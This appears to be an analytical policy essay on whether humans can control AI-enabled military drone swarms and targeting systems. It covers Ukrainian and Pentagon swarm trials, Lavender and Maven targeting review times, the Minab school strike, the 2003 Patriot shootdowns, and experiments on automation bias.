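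InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a report by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes a Pentagon trial in June 2026 in which drones from several companies had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some of the drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area assigned for the operation, and the commanders rejected the targets. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert. If so, every drone with that training was liable to make the same mistake.

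Drones can also pass mistakes to each other. If one drone scouts for several others, they all depend on how its software interprets the image. Sharing information can also reduce mistakes, though holders of this view tend to say less about that. Suppose three drones look at the same object and go with the majority. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about once in 850 cases, so a swarm could be considerably more accurate than a single drone. If all three share the same fault, the chance of a mistake is still 2 percent. Different sensors or differently trained software would make the votes more independent, but a fleet of identical drones is cheaper to build and maintain.

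Shared mistakes are at least easy to find if somebody looks. A commander who checks ten of the 100 targets has only an 18 percent chance of finding an independent mistake, but would find a mistake shared by all the drones at the first target. The commander has to look at the picture itself, though, because a label that reads "military vehicle, 98 percent" would only repeat the software's mistake.

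### What swarms have done so far

The best-documented combat swarms are small, and people have kept at least some role in choosing their targets. The table shows the Ukrainian missions alongside American demonstrations and trials.

| Use or test | Vehicles | Who chose the target | Combat or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian units with Swarmer software, reported in September 2025 | Usually 3, up to 8 | Operator set the search zone and ordered the attack | Combat |
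| Auterion in Florida, January 2026 | 3 | Operator set the objectives and authorised force | Demonstration with explosives |
| Pentagon's Swarm Forge trial, June 2026 | Number not public | Software proposed, commanders accepted or refused | Trial |
| Auterion's tank attack in Maryland, reported in August 2026 | 5 | Operator marked five points on the tank | Demonstration with chalk |
| Pentagon's software for mixed fleets, November 2026 | Number not announced | Not announced | Development contest |

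Most public information about the Ukrainian missions comes from a Wall Street Journal report on the software company Swarmer. *Drone Swarms Go to War* summarises it. In a typical mission, one drone scouts and two others carry small bombs. The operator sets a zone to search, orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video and can abort the mission. The software decides when each bomber attacks, based on its distance from the target, bombs and remaining battery power. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, notes that the drones also adapt if a battery runs low.

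The crew of three (an operator, a planner and a navigator) flies three drones. First-person-view drones need three to six people each, so this system needs far fewer people per drone, but it is still far from one person commanding hundreds. The software's designers intend it to manage up to 690 drones. At the time of the report, they had tested it with 25 and were preparing a test with 100.

Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* relays the same report with a small but important difference. In its version, the operator gives the drones a zone and "the command to engage when it is spotted", meaning the enemy position. This could describe either of two procedures that would look much the same from the ground. If the operator gives the command after seeing the position on video, a person has chosen the target, but if the command goes out with the zone, before anyone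 has seen anything, the drones choose the target and the swarm is an autonomous weapon.

Two other features limit the operator's control. The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit meant to make it harder to jam. At 15 metres a second, a drone covers 900 metres in that time, so an order to abort could arrive after the bomb has fallen. The drones also continue to attack until they classify the target as destroyed. An error could lead them to keep bombing a trench whose occupants are already dead or trying to surrender.

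Sources disagree on whether these missions were swarm attacks. In *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026), Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, says that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet". A second Ukrainian officer said that his unit alone had used Swarmer's technology more than a hundred times. Both could be right, because Pavlenko defined swarming as a coordinated strike without operator involvement, which would exclude missions in which an operator orders the attack. The number of drones per mission is also uncertain. The second officer knew of at most eight in one mission, while Swarmer claims, according to UNITED24 Media, that real deployments have involved more than ten.

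Auterion, an American company that makes drone software, has shown its swarms mostly on test ranges. In a Florida demonstration against inflatable tanks, a single operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to Auterion. Army Recognition reports that the operator set the objectives and authorised lethal force, while software handled the navigation, the formation and the final approach.

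For the demonstration in Maryland, the company bought a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator looked at the tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five patches of the image, lifted a red cover and pressed a button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another, carrying chalk in place of explosives. Because a person had chosen the target and the points of impact, the demonstration is stronger evidence about guidance than about whether an operator can supervise a swarm that searches for its own targets.

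Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Manson that drones with the company's technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with software that helps identify the target. Those drones attacked one at a time. Meier said a human commander always checks the target, but the technology could already do the whole job without one. He called the choice of whether to use it that way a political decision.

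Larger and more independent swarms are coming. SOFREP's *Auterion's Drone Swarm Demo Shows How Future Wars Will Be Fought* describes a test near Munich with ten drones of two types from three manufacturers, and Auterion has since controlled two swarms of 11 drones each. In August 2026, a Black Hawk helicopter in the United States launched a group of Altius-700 drones that detected targets autonomously and exchanged data, according to Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026). Rozouvan's *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* (2026) reports that a joint venture between Auterion and a Ukrainian firm plans to supply Ukraine with thousands of drones that can run swarming software.

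The Pentagon wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Its programme for this, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, had advanced by November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), but the results will stay private until the contest ends. Later phases go beyond moving vehicles to sharing information about targets, and they finish with what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination", according to DroneDJ (2026).

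Operators are supposed to give their orders in plain language. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announces a contest for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the organisations behind the contest, said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". In the same statement, he said he wanted to act faster to overwhelm adversaries. It will be hard to maintain that understanding at greater speed if the fleet is large.

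*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's part in the contest is limited to translating voice commands and excludes operating the swarm and targeting. Defence officials quoted by The Decoder also want to confine generative AI to translation. That keeps it from firing weapons, but it can still mistranslate an order. "Clear the road to the bridge" could mean removing obstacles or attacking everything on the road. If the software picks the wrong meaning, it sends the same wrong order to every vehicle, causing a correlated error before any drone has observed a target. Reading the order back to the commander in plain words would catch some of these mistakes, if the commander has time to listen.

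None of this settles whether people can control a large swarm. An operator can probably keep track of three drones, or even eight, without solving any of the problems Verbruggen describes. The June trial is better evidence, because software proposed the wrong targets and people stopped it. But the commanders were not under fire and knew they were in a test.

### Could a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

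Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, goes further than most. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), he classed swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous as weapons of mass destruction. He argued that such swarms could cause harm on a very large scale and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Activists had already dramatised this fear in a 2017 film, mentioned by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, about swarms carrying out mass attacks on individuals.

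A low error rate can make Kallenborn's point about civilians look weaker than it is. If a swarm examines all 1,000 vehicles in a district, 20 of which are military, and is wrong 2 percent of the time, it will correctly pick out about 20 military vehicles and wrongly pick out about 20 of the 980 civilian ones. About half of its targets would be civilian. Still, the swarm would not attack the other 960 civilian vehicles, whereas a nuclear weapon would destroy them all.

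The claim about scale is weaker. A United Nations commission decided in 1948 that weapons of mass destruction include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. The charge on a very small drone could kill someone close by but not bring down a building. If an attacker launched 10,000 such drones, half failed or were shot down, and half of the rest killed one person each, the attack would kill 2,500 people. That would be an atrocity comparable to some chemical attacks, but far smaller than a nuclear attack on a city. It would also take more than a thousand times as many drones as the largest swarm the Ukrainian officer knew of.

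Short range and defences also reduce the danger, though perhaps not for long. Small battery-powered drones cannot fly far, so somebody has to bring them close to the target. The Black Hawk demonstration shows one way to do this. People can also shelter indoors from small drones more easily than from gas or radiation. Pavlenko said that when Russia launches hundreds of drones over 200 kilometres, they do not arrive together, which gives Ukraine time to react. Coordinated drones might arrive together and remove that time.

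Kallenborn's argument is most persuasive on the number of people an attack requires. At three to six people per drone, 10,000 first-person-view drones would need 30,000 to 60,000 people, and some of them would refuse, make mistakes or tell somebody. A fully autonomous swarm might need only a handful. It would then resemble nuclear and chemical weapons in allowing a few people to kill a great many, whatever the size of its warheads.

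No swarm in the table clearly belongs to Kallenborn's class. Operators or commanders had some say in choosing targets in all the attacks and trials, although the Ukrainian missions would come close if the order to engage went out before anyone had seen the target. "Weapon of mass destruction" is therefore a poor description of today's military swarms. But if Meier is right about what the technology can already do, an army could remove the human check without changing the drones or their explosives. A swarm's size and a software setting would then determine whether it belonged to the class, and an inspector examining the drones could not tell which setting the army would use in a war.

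## The view that speed and numbers are needed and can be made safe

Many officers and some scholars accept that swarms are hard to supervise but still want them, because they expect an army without swarms to lose to one that has them. They think commanders can make swarms safe enough by limiting where, when and at what the weapons fire. They often cite the record of warships, whose guns have been able to fire automatically at incoming missiles since the 1980s.

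### Why armies want autonomy and numbers

The most practical reason for letting drones attack on their own is jamming. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, once oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons. He told the podcast host Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that Russian jammers were constantly cutting Ukrainian pilots off from their drones. Fibre-optic cables avoid jamming but can be cut. Some Ukrainian drones can therefore fly the last kilometre alone, using a stored library of targets they may hit. Horowitz considers this ability indispensable for armies that fight under heavy jamming.

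Jamming is a strong reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has started. If the pilot picked out a tank before the link failed, the drone is carrying out a human decision. Jamming is a weaker reason to let a drone spend an hour looking for its own target, since the drone could fly home instead. But if an army's drones always flew home when jammed, the enemy would be safe from them wherever it could jam them.

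Some threats also leave no time for a human decision. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes armoured vehicles that detect a rocket-propelled grenade and shoot it down before the crew knows about it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. A ship's crew might have time to approve one shot in that period, but not 20.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, published by the National Defense University in Washington, extends the argument to command as a whole. Annett expects faster decisions to be decisive and wants officers to exercise "human authority at machine speed". Machine speed is by definition too fast for people to exercise that authority during the fighting. Annett's actual proposals are more modest. People would approve the decisions that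 commit a force to a fight, supervise the rest, and build escalation thresholds into the software beforehand. The case for speed is also weaker in command than on the ship, because much of the time pressure in planning is induced.

John Bolen (2025), a US Army major writing in a Marine Corps University journal, makes a detailed case for large numbers of drones in *Achtung—Swarm!* He proposes "swarm maneuver groups" that would go deep into enemy territory ahead of the troops. One regiment for use over land would have 1,012 drones, and a corps of nine such regiments would have about 9,100. If people flew them the way Ukrainian crews fly first-person-view drones, a single regiment would need 3,000 to 6,000 people, and the American services already struggle to recruit. Bolen also writes that coalition aircraft attacked more than 40,000 ground targets in 43 days in the 1991 Gulf War, and that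 a war with China might involve 100,000 or more, with a smaller US Air Force.

Large numbers of cheap drones might also help a weaker side deter a stronger one. Bolen cites a RAND war game in which 500 low-cost drones over the Taiwan Strait helped the defenders destroy more than 70 percent of the Chinese fleet. A government that expected such losses might not send the fleet. But the drones only found the ships and passed on their positions, and anti-ship missiles sank them. The result supports using large numbers of drones that share information, but it provides little evidence about whether drones should choose what to attack.

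Large numbers of drones can also help an aggressor. In 2019, 18 attack drones and several cruise missiles got past a Patriot battery and hit Saudi oil refineries. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, describes a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which building up cyber weapons favours attackers at first and defenders later, and notes that drone swarms could follow the same pattern. The first few hundred drones might find gaps in a defence, but more drones would achieve little once the defender had enough interceptors to close every gap. If so, the most dangerous years could be those after attackers have built up swarms but before defenders have enough interceptors.

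Supporters can also argue that governments find it easier to accept the loss of a machine than the death of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That is only one case, and having no crew at risk can also tempt commanders into more dangerous missions. Bolen wants commanders to treat the drones as expendable so that they can try "audacious, high-risk, high-reward operations" that would kill too many crew members if the craft were crewed. The people under attack would still die, and their government would still have to decide how to respond.

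### Forty years of automatic defence

About 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, according to Horowitz. The best known is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. If more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on the automatic mode and the gun picks its own targets. The Aegis system on American ships has a similar mode, called Auto-Special, which follows rules written in advance. The Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome protect places on land. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that Phalanx-type guns, which most navies use, already meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

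These systems are easier to trust than an attacking swarm because they guard a place their operators know, such as a base or the air around their own ship, and look for a narrow class of targets. Hardly anything harmless flies straight at a warship at the speed of a missile, so even imperfect software will seldom have a harmless object to pick. The Patriot has a harder task because friendly aircraft share the sky with its targets. According to CNAS, after it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military in effect took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

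The operators are also nearby. They can see what else is in the area, turn the system off, and are among the first to die if it fails. The system is only defensive, firing at things that are already attacking, so it has no targets once the attack stops.

Even campaigners for human control accept automatic missile defence. The Future of Life Institute's *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* exempts it because the targets are not people. The precedent therefore shows that automatic fire can be acceptable, which few people in the debate deny, but not that it stays acceptable when conditions change. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, grants that autonomous attacks have many military advantages but raises concerns about using modern AI in a much wider range of settings than older, more bounded systems faced.

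Radar-hunting missiles are a closer precedent for attack. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is ahead fires the missile, which later switches on its own sensor and dives at the radar it finds. Horowitz notes that nobody supervises the missile after launch and that the radar might be on the roof of a school. Armies have accepted that risk for decades, partly because the alternative used to be bombing the whole area. But the pilot has a particular radar in mind, and the flight is short. A swarm searching a district is not limited to a particular target or a short flight unless someone imposes those limits.

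### What an attacking swarm keeps

Bolen would also let swarms attack without human approval only inside "reconnaissance strike zones", blocks of airspace and ground that commanders mark out beforehand. He reports that Azerbaijan used such zones against Armenia in 2020. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a person in the loop, but Bolen would still require the swarms to wait for authorisation at national level.

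Most of the other conditions would no longer hold on a raid. The swarm would attack headquarters, depots, telephone networks and power plants, and stay in enemy territory for as long as its supplies lasted. People could give it new tasks through special control drones, but drones cut off by jamming would either follow their algorithms or make a final attack. Bolen acknowledges that software for telling friend from foe has to improve, especially near large civilian populations.

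He also wants the swarms stored close to the enemy and programmed to carry out war plans "on human approval or engagement criteria being met". They could take off without human approval if sensors detected the start of an enemy first strike. That would link warning directly to response, so a false alarm could send a thousand drones into the air near the enemy's border.

The same swarm could meet most of the conditions in another role. Bolen suggests using it as a shield around transport aircraft, with drones ramming incoming missiles. Smaller interceptors already work in a similar way. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* (2026) describes a half-kilogram Swedish weapon that hunts other drones and can operate without a radio link. The operator loses the veto, but the class of targets stays narrow, and a mistake would usually mean destroying the wrong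 drone.

### The Swedish test

A test in Sweden in January 2026, which the press reported in September, shows what bounded autonomy can look like in an attack. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), people defined the mission, set its limits and started it. A small BAE Systems drone running software from the Swedish company Scaleout then flew over a snowy test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. A pilot with a working link stood by throughout but never intervened. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn.

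The drone was an autonomous weapon, but people had decided in advance where it could attack. The table compares it with a ship's gun and Bolen's proposal.

| Condition | Ship's automatic gun | Swedish test drone | Swarm maneuver group on a raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Air around its own ship | Area on a map drawn by people | Zone deep in enemy territory |
| Targets | Fast objects approaching the ship | Several objects, ranked by value | Headquarters, depots, power plants and others |
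| Operators | On board, able to switch it off | Pilot on standby with a working link | Far away, with a link the enemy will try to jam |
| Duration | Until the attack stops | One flight | As long as supplies last |
| Purpose | Defence | Attack | Attack, possibly pre-emptive |

A boundary helps more when the people who draw it know where the military vehicles are. In the earlier example of a district with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, about half of the swarm's targets were civilian because its software was wrong 2 percent of the time. If commanders confine the swarm to a tenth of the district and the vehicles are evenly spread, it attacks about two civilian vehicles and two military ones. It does less harm, but the civilian share is unchanged. If scouts have found that all 20 military vehicles are in that tenth, the civilian share falls to one in eleven.

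A narrower class of targets also helps. If software that attacks only tanks mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank, a search past 98 civilian vehicles leads to a wrong attack about one time in ten. Time limits matter because the other limits go out of date. By noon, families leaving the area may fill a road that was empty when an officer drew the zone at dawn.

The Swedish test doesn't show how well such limits work in war. It involved one drone on a range where the organisers controlled what was on the ground, and the pilot kept the link to the drone, which jamming would cut. BAE's press release about the event didn't mention the strike, so there is little public information about the test.

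Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), which covers trials at the same site with a different drone, says that armies can set the degree of autonomy to suit their rules of engagement. The software in those trials looked for missile launchers, command vehicles and radars. Such a narrow list protects civilians, but the loss of this equipment could alarm a nuclear-armed state. Scaleout also expects camouflage and new kinds of target to make the software less accurate over time, and offers updates that can be sent to entire swarms. An update could correct a mistake shared across a swarm or introduce one, and the army would then be using a weapon slightly different from the one that passed its tests.

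### When speed steadies a crisis and when it does not

A government could follow all these limits and still have to decide whether to strike first. Horowitz examined this problem in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's introduction to a talk on the article, he focused on two features of autonomous weapons, which may act faster and may leave people with less control over what happens in battle.

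As Grauer summarises the argument, speed could tempt a government to strike first, but its leaders may hold back because they cannot be sure that their own weapons will work or how the enemy's software will respond. Suppose they give a first strike an 80 percent chance of success if their software works as it did in tests and the enemy's responds as they expect. If they think each condition has a 70 percent chance of being met, and the attack fails unless both are, its overall chance of success is only 39 percent. Secrecy makes an encounter between two swarms hard to predict, and can therefore make leaders reluctant to start one.

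This is a problem for the claim that testing makes swarms safe. If better tests raise the leaders' confidence in their own software from 70 to 95 percent, the chance of a successful first strike rises to 53 percent. The tests would then make an accident less likely but a deliberate attack more attractive. They are probably still worth having, since an army that is wrong about its own weapons can start a war by mistake.

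Doubt restrains leaders only if they have a tolerable alternative. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warns that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat, and that conventional autonomous weapons pose a potentially large risk in a crisis. A government that expects to lose within hours may gamble on a 39 percent chance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) adds that fear of such a defeat could lead nuclear-armed states to let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to launch on warning of an attack. He counters that these states already plan for losing a conventional war. In his account, the deciding factor is whether a state is confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, since a confident state has less reason to take risks with automation.

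Horowitz also expects people to overrate a new technology at first and often to underrate it later, once they have seen it fail. If so, fast autonomous weapons would be most dangerous early on, when leaders trust them too much. Grauer's summary of the 2019 article describes less near-term risk, at least from arms races, and more uncertainty about the long term.

History gives this view some support. Grauer also describes a study by Caitlin Talmadge, which found that new weapons in the Cold War rarely created pressure to escalate by themselves and mostly sped up pressures that political and military choices had already created. However, those weapons did not pick their own targets, so the finding may not apply to drone swarms.

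### Self-interest and trust

Horowitz expects armies to limit autonomous weapons out of self-interest. He writes that militaries "want their systems to work", and a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well. Commanders whose lives depend on a weapon have good reason to test it, and leaders dislike anything that takes decisions about escalation out of their hands. He told Schneider that he was "not that worried" about a rogue American swarm, because a responsible person would still have to activate it, though he acknowledged that some other militaries might be a concern. He worries more about senior leaders who trust AI tools' advice too much.

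The argument is strongest when a weapon's mistakes harm the army using it, because a gun that shoots down its own side's helicopters is defective whatever the enemy does. It is weaker when the mistakes harm other people. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove from wreckage that Russia lets AI choose a drone's final target. On 6 July one such drone, apparently heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. If the investigators are right, Russia is testing the technology where its failures mostly hurt Ukrainians.

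Critics also reply that one side can be cautious only if it trusts the other to be cautious too. An army that keeps a person in the loop while its enemy does not may lose the first exchange, and neither side can inspect the other's software settings. Horowitz partly accepts this argument in a 2019 article, which says an arms race could follow if fear of what rivals are building outweighs officers' unease about unproven weapons.

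*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races to deploy risky technology, suggests when that is likely. If two rivals are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the weaker one does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the weaker one is close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. A rival that is slightly behind may therefore be more reckless than one that has caught up. The model does not show which description fits any real pair of countries, but military planners who call for more speed have the hostile, closely matched case in mind.

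Trust matters less if an army can survive being wrong about its enemy. Horowitz makes this point about nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, and it also applies to drones. Bolen wants his swarms spread out, hidden and hardened, and he also wants them to take off automatically at the first sign of an attack. If these protections worked, most of the drones would survive the opening minutes on the ground, and the army could wait for a person to confirm the warning before launching them.

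## Can people check targets at the pace machines produce them?

Having an officer approve targets makes an attack safer only if the officer catches mistakes. Supporters of fast weapons count on officers to do so, while critics expect officers to approve whatever the software proposes. Most of the evidence comes from the wars in Gaza and Iran, where armed forces used decision-support systems and a person formally approved the strikes.

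### Gaza

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine raised this to 100 a day in 2021. He said the military attacked half of the new targets. He was describing the Gospel, which proposes buildings. His figures often appear alongside another, about 20 seconds of review per target, but that one concerns Lavender, a different program that proposes people.

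The Lavender figures come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazines +972 and Local Call. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of the magazines' article. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people. In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to attack someone at home had to cross-check the evidence against him and find out where he lived and when he was there. About two weeks into this war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

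One officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from a voice, because the army assumed that the militants included no women. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not the error B. described as the most common, in which a militant had passed his phone to a son, brother or other man.

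The 10 percent error rate is also less reliable than it looks, mainly because it applied only to the cut-off score and the definition of a militant that the checkers used. B. said that officers lowered the cut-off on days when they ran short of targets, and that under broader definitions Lavender started flagging police officers and civil defence workers. Sample size was a smaller problem, since a random sample of 300 names would put the true rate within about three percentage points. If the 10 percent rate did apply to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

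The Israeli military rejects this account. IDF (2024), a statement last updated in October 2026, calls it "completely false" that the tools select targets by themselves. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says an analyst must examine each target independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it before an operational commander decides whether to strike. According to NZ Herald, the military also said the tools had reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate.

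The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the statement mostly sets out what the rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks. A 20-second check could even appear in the files as an analyst's examination. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. The accounts of six officers with first-hand experience are good evidence that some reviews were this short, but not of how common such reviews were or how long they continued. One of the officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two.

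Longer reviews would not have prevented all of the harm. Two officers said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilians to be killed for each junior militant. A reviewer with an hour for each file could have followed that rule and still approved strikes that killed civilians. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning.

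Some of the hurry seems to have been unnecessary. At 20 minutes a name, 50 analysts working eight hours a day could check a list of 37,000 in about a month, or 12,300 hours of work. The army mostly attacked these men at home at night, so few of them can have been about to fire at anyone. B. said that superiors shouted for more targets. Another officer defended the short checks, saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. That may be true for a commander whose troops would meet those militants in the following days, but it is a judgement about priorities, and more staff would have changed it.

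### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

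The time for each target depends on how many teams share the work, so these numbers don't prove that nobody checked the targets properly, though some critics treat them as proof. The table assumes that teams work around the clock and that each target needs one review.

| Review teams | Time per target, first day (1,000 targets) | Time per target, average day (340 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
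| 5 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |

One team would have time for little more than a glance at each target. Twenty teams would have almost half an hour for each, enough to read a file, look at recent images and ask a question. The real time could be longer than the table shows, since planners can choose fixed targets such as radar sites and headquarters weeks before a war. It could be shorter if the teams also had to review proposals that never led to a strike. Extra teams do not help at a step that one person has to perform. If a single commander had approved all the targets on the first day, they would have had 86 seconds for each, however many analysts had worked on the files.

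The Pentagon has not published the number of teams. Its officials insist that people review the targets and that commanders decide on every strike. The public staffing figures cover specialists in protecting civilians. According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs the war, cut its own civilian-harm team from ten to one. These teams were not the only reviewers. But if Central Command's one remaining specialist had tried to look at every target from the first day in a 12-hour shift, they would have had 43 seconds for each, compared with seven minutes for a team of ten.

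### The school in Minab

On that first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and military databases still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note identifying it as a school.

Accounts of AI's part in the Minab school strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error, not new technology, was probably the cause. In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the review found that outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. The headline goes further than these findings by naming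 only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired US Army general David Petraeus said he believed that a person made the final decision. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

Human error and reliance on AI can both explain the strike. Somebody failed to update a record, software turned the record into a proposal, and whoever approved the strike missed the mistake. More time might not have helped, since the sources reviewers can check matter as much as the time they have. A reviewer rereading the same database for 29 minutes would have found the same wrong entry, but two minutes with a recent image or a public map might have revealed a school.

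### Figures that would settle it

With staffing figures, investigators could use the table to estimate real review times. They would also need to know how many proposals the reviewers rejected, although that number is easy to misread. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If the reviewers reject 20, they have caught at most a fifth of the errors. If they reject 100, they might have caught all the errors, but rejecting 100 at random would catch only about ten, and about a tenth of the approved targets would still be wrong.

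The most useful figure is the share of errors that reviewers catch. An army could measure it during exercises by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many get through, then repeating the test with more target files per hour. Neither Israel nor the United States has published results from such a test of its wartime reviewers.

Records from real operations may not show how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when journalists and others asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Hehir campaigns for limits on such systems at the Future of Life Institute. If the reply was accurate, the Pentagon could not have calculated an error rate for those strikes.

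### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot shootdowns are older, but investigators published far more about them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed.

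The crew had about one minute to decide. They followed their rules for self-defence and fired. The board found that the classification rules covered many kinds of missile from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the full picture of the airspace. They had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

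There was no missile, but the time pressure seemed unavoidable because a real one would have struck the battery within moments. The board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the Tornado's course would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. The crew could not have known this, and waiting might have killed them if the warning had been right. Better information would have made the choice easier, even with no more time to decide.

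On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, again after the system mistook an aircraft for a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report on Patriot's performance in the war that the system ran largely automatically and that the army trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past as many as 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

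These accidents are the best-documented evidence that trained soldiers with the authority to stop a machine may fail to do so. They are weaker evidence about Lavender or Maven, because the people reviewing those systems' output rarely face an incoming missile and could usually take longer if their superiors let them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), asked 80 students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. All had gauges they knew to be reliable, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted,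 students followed it about 65 percent of the time. In a related simulator study, nearly all the airline pilots who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire.

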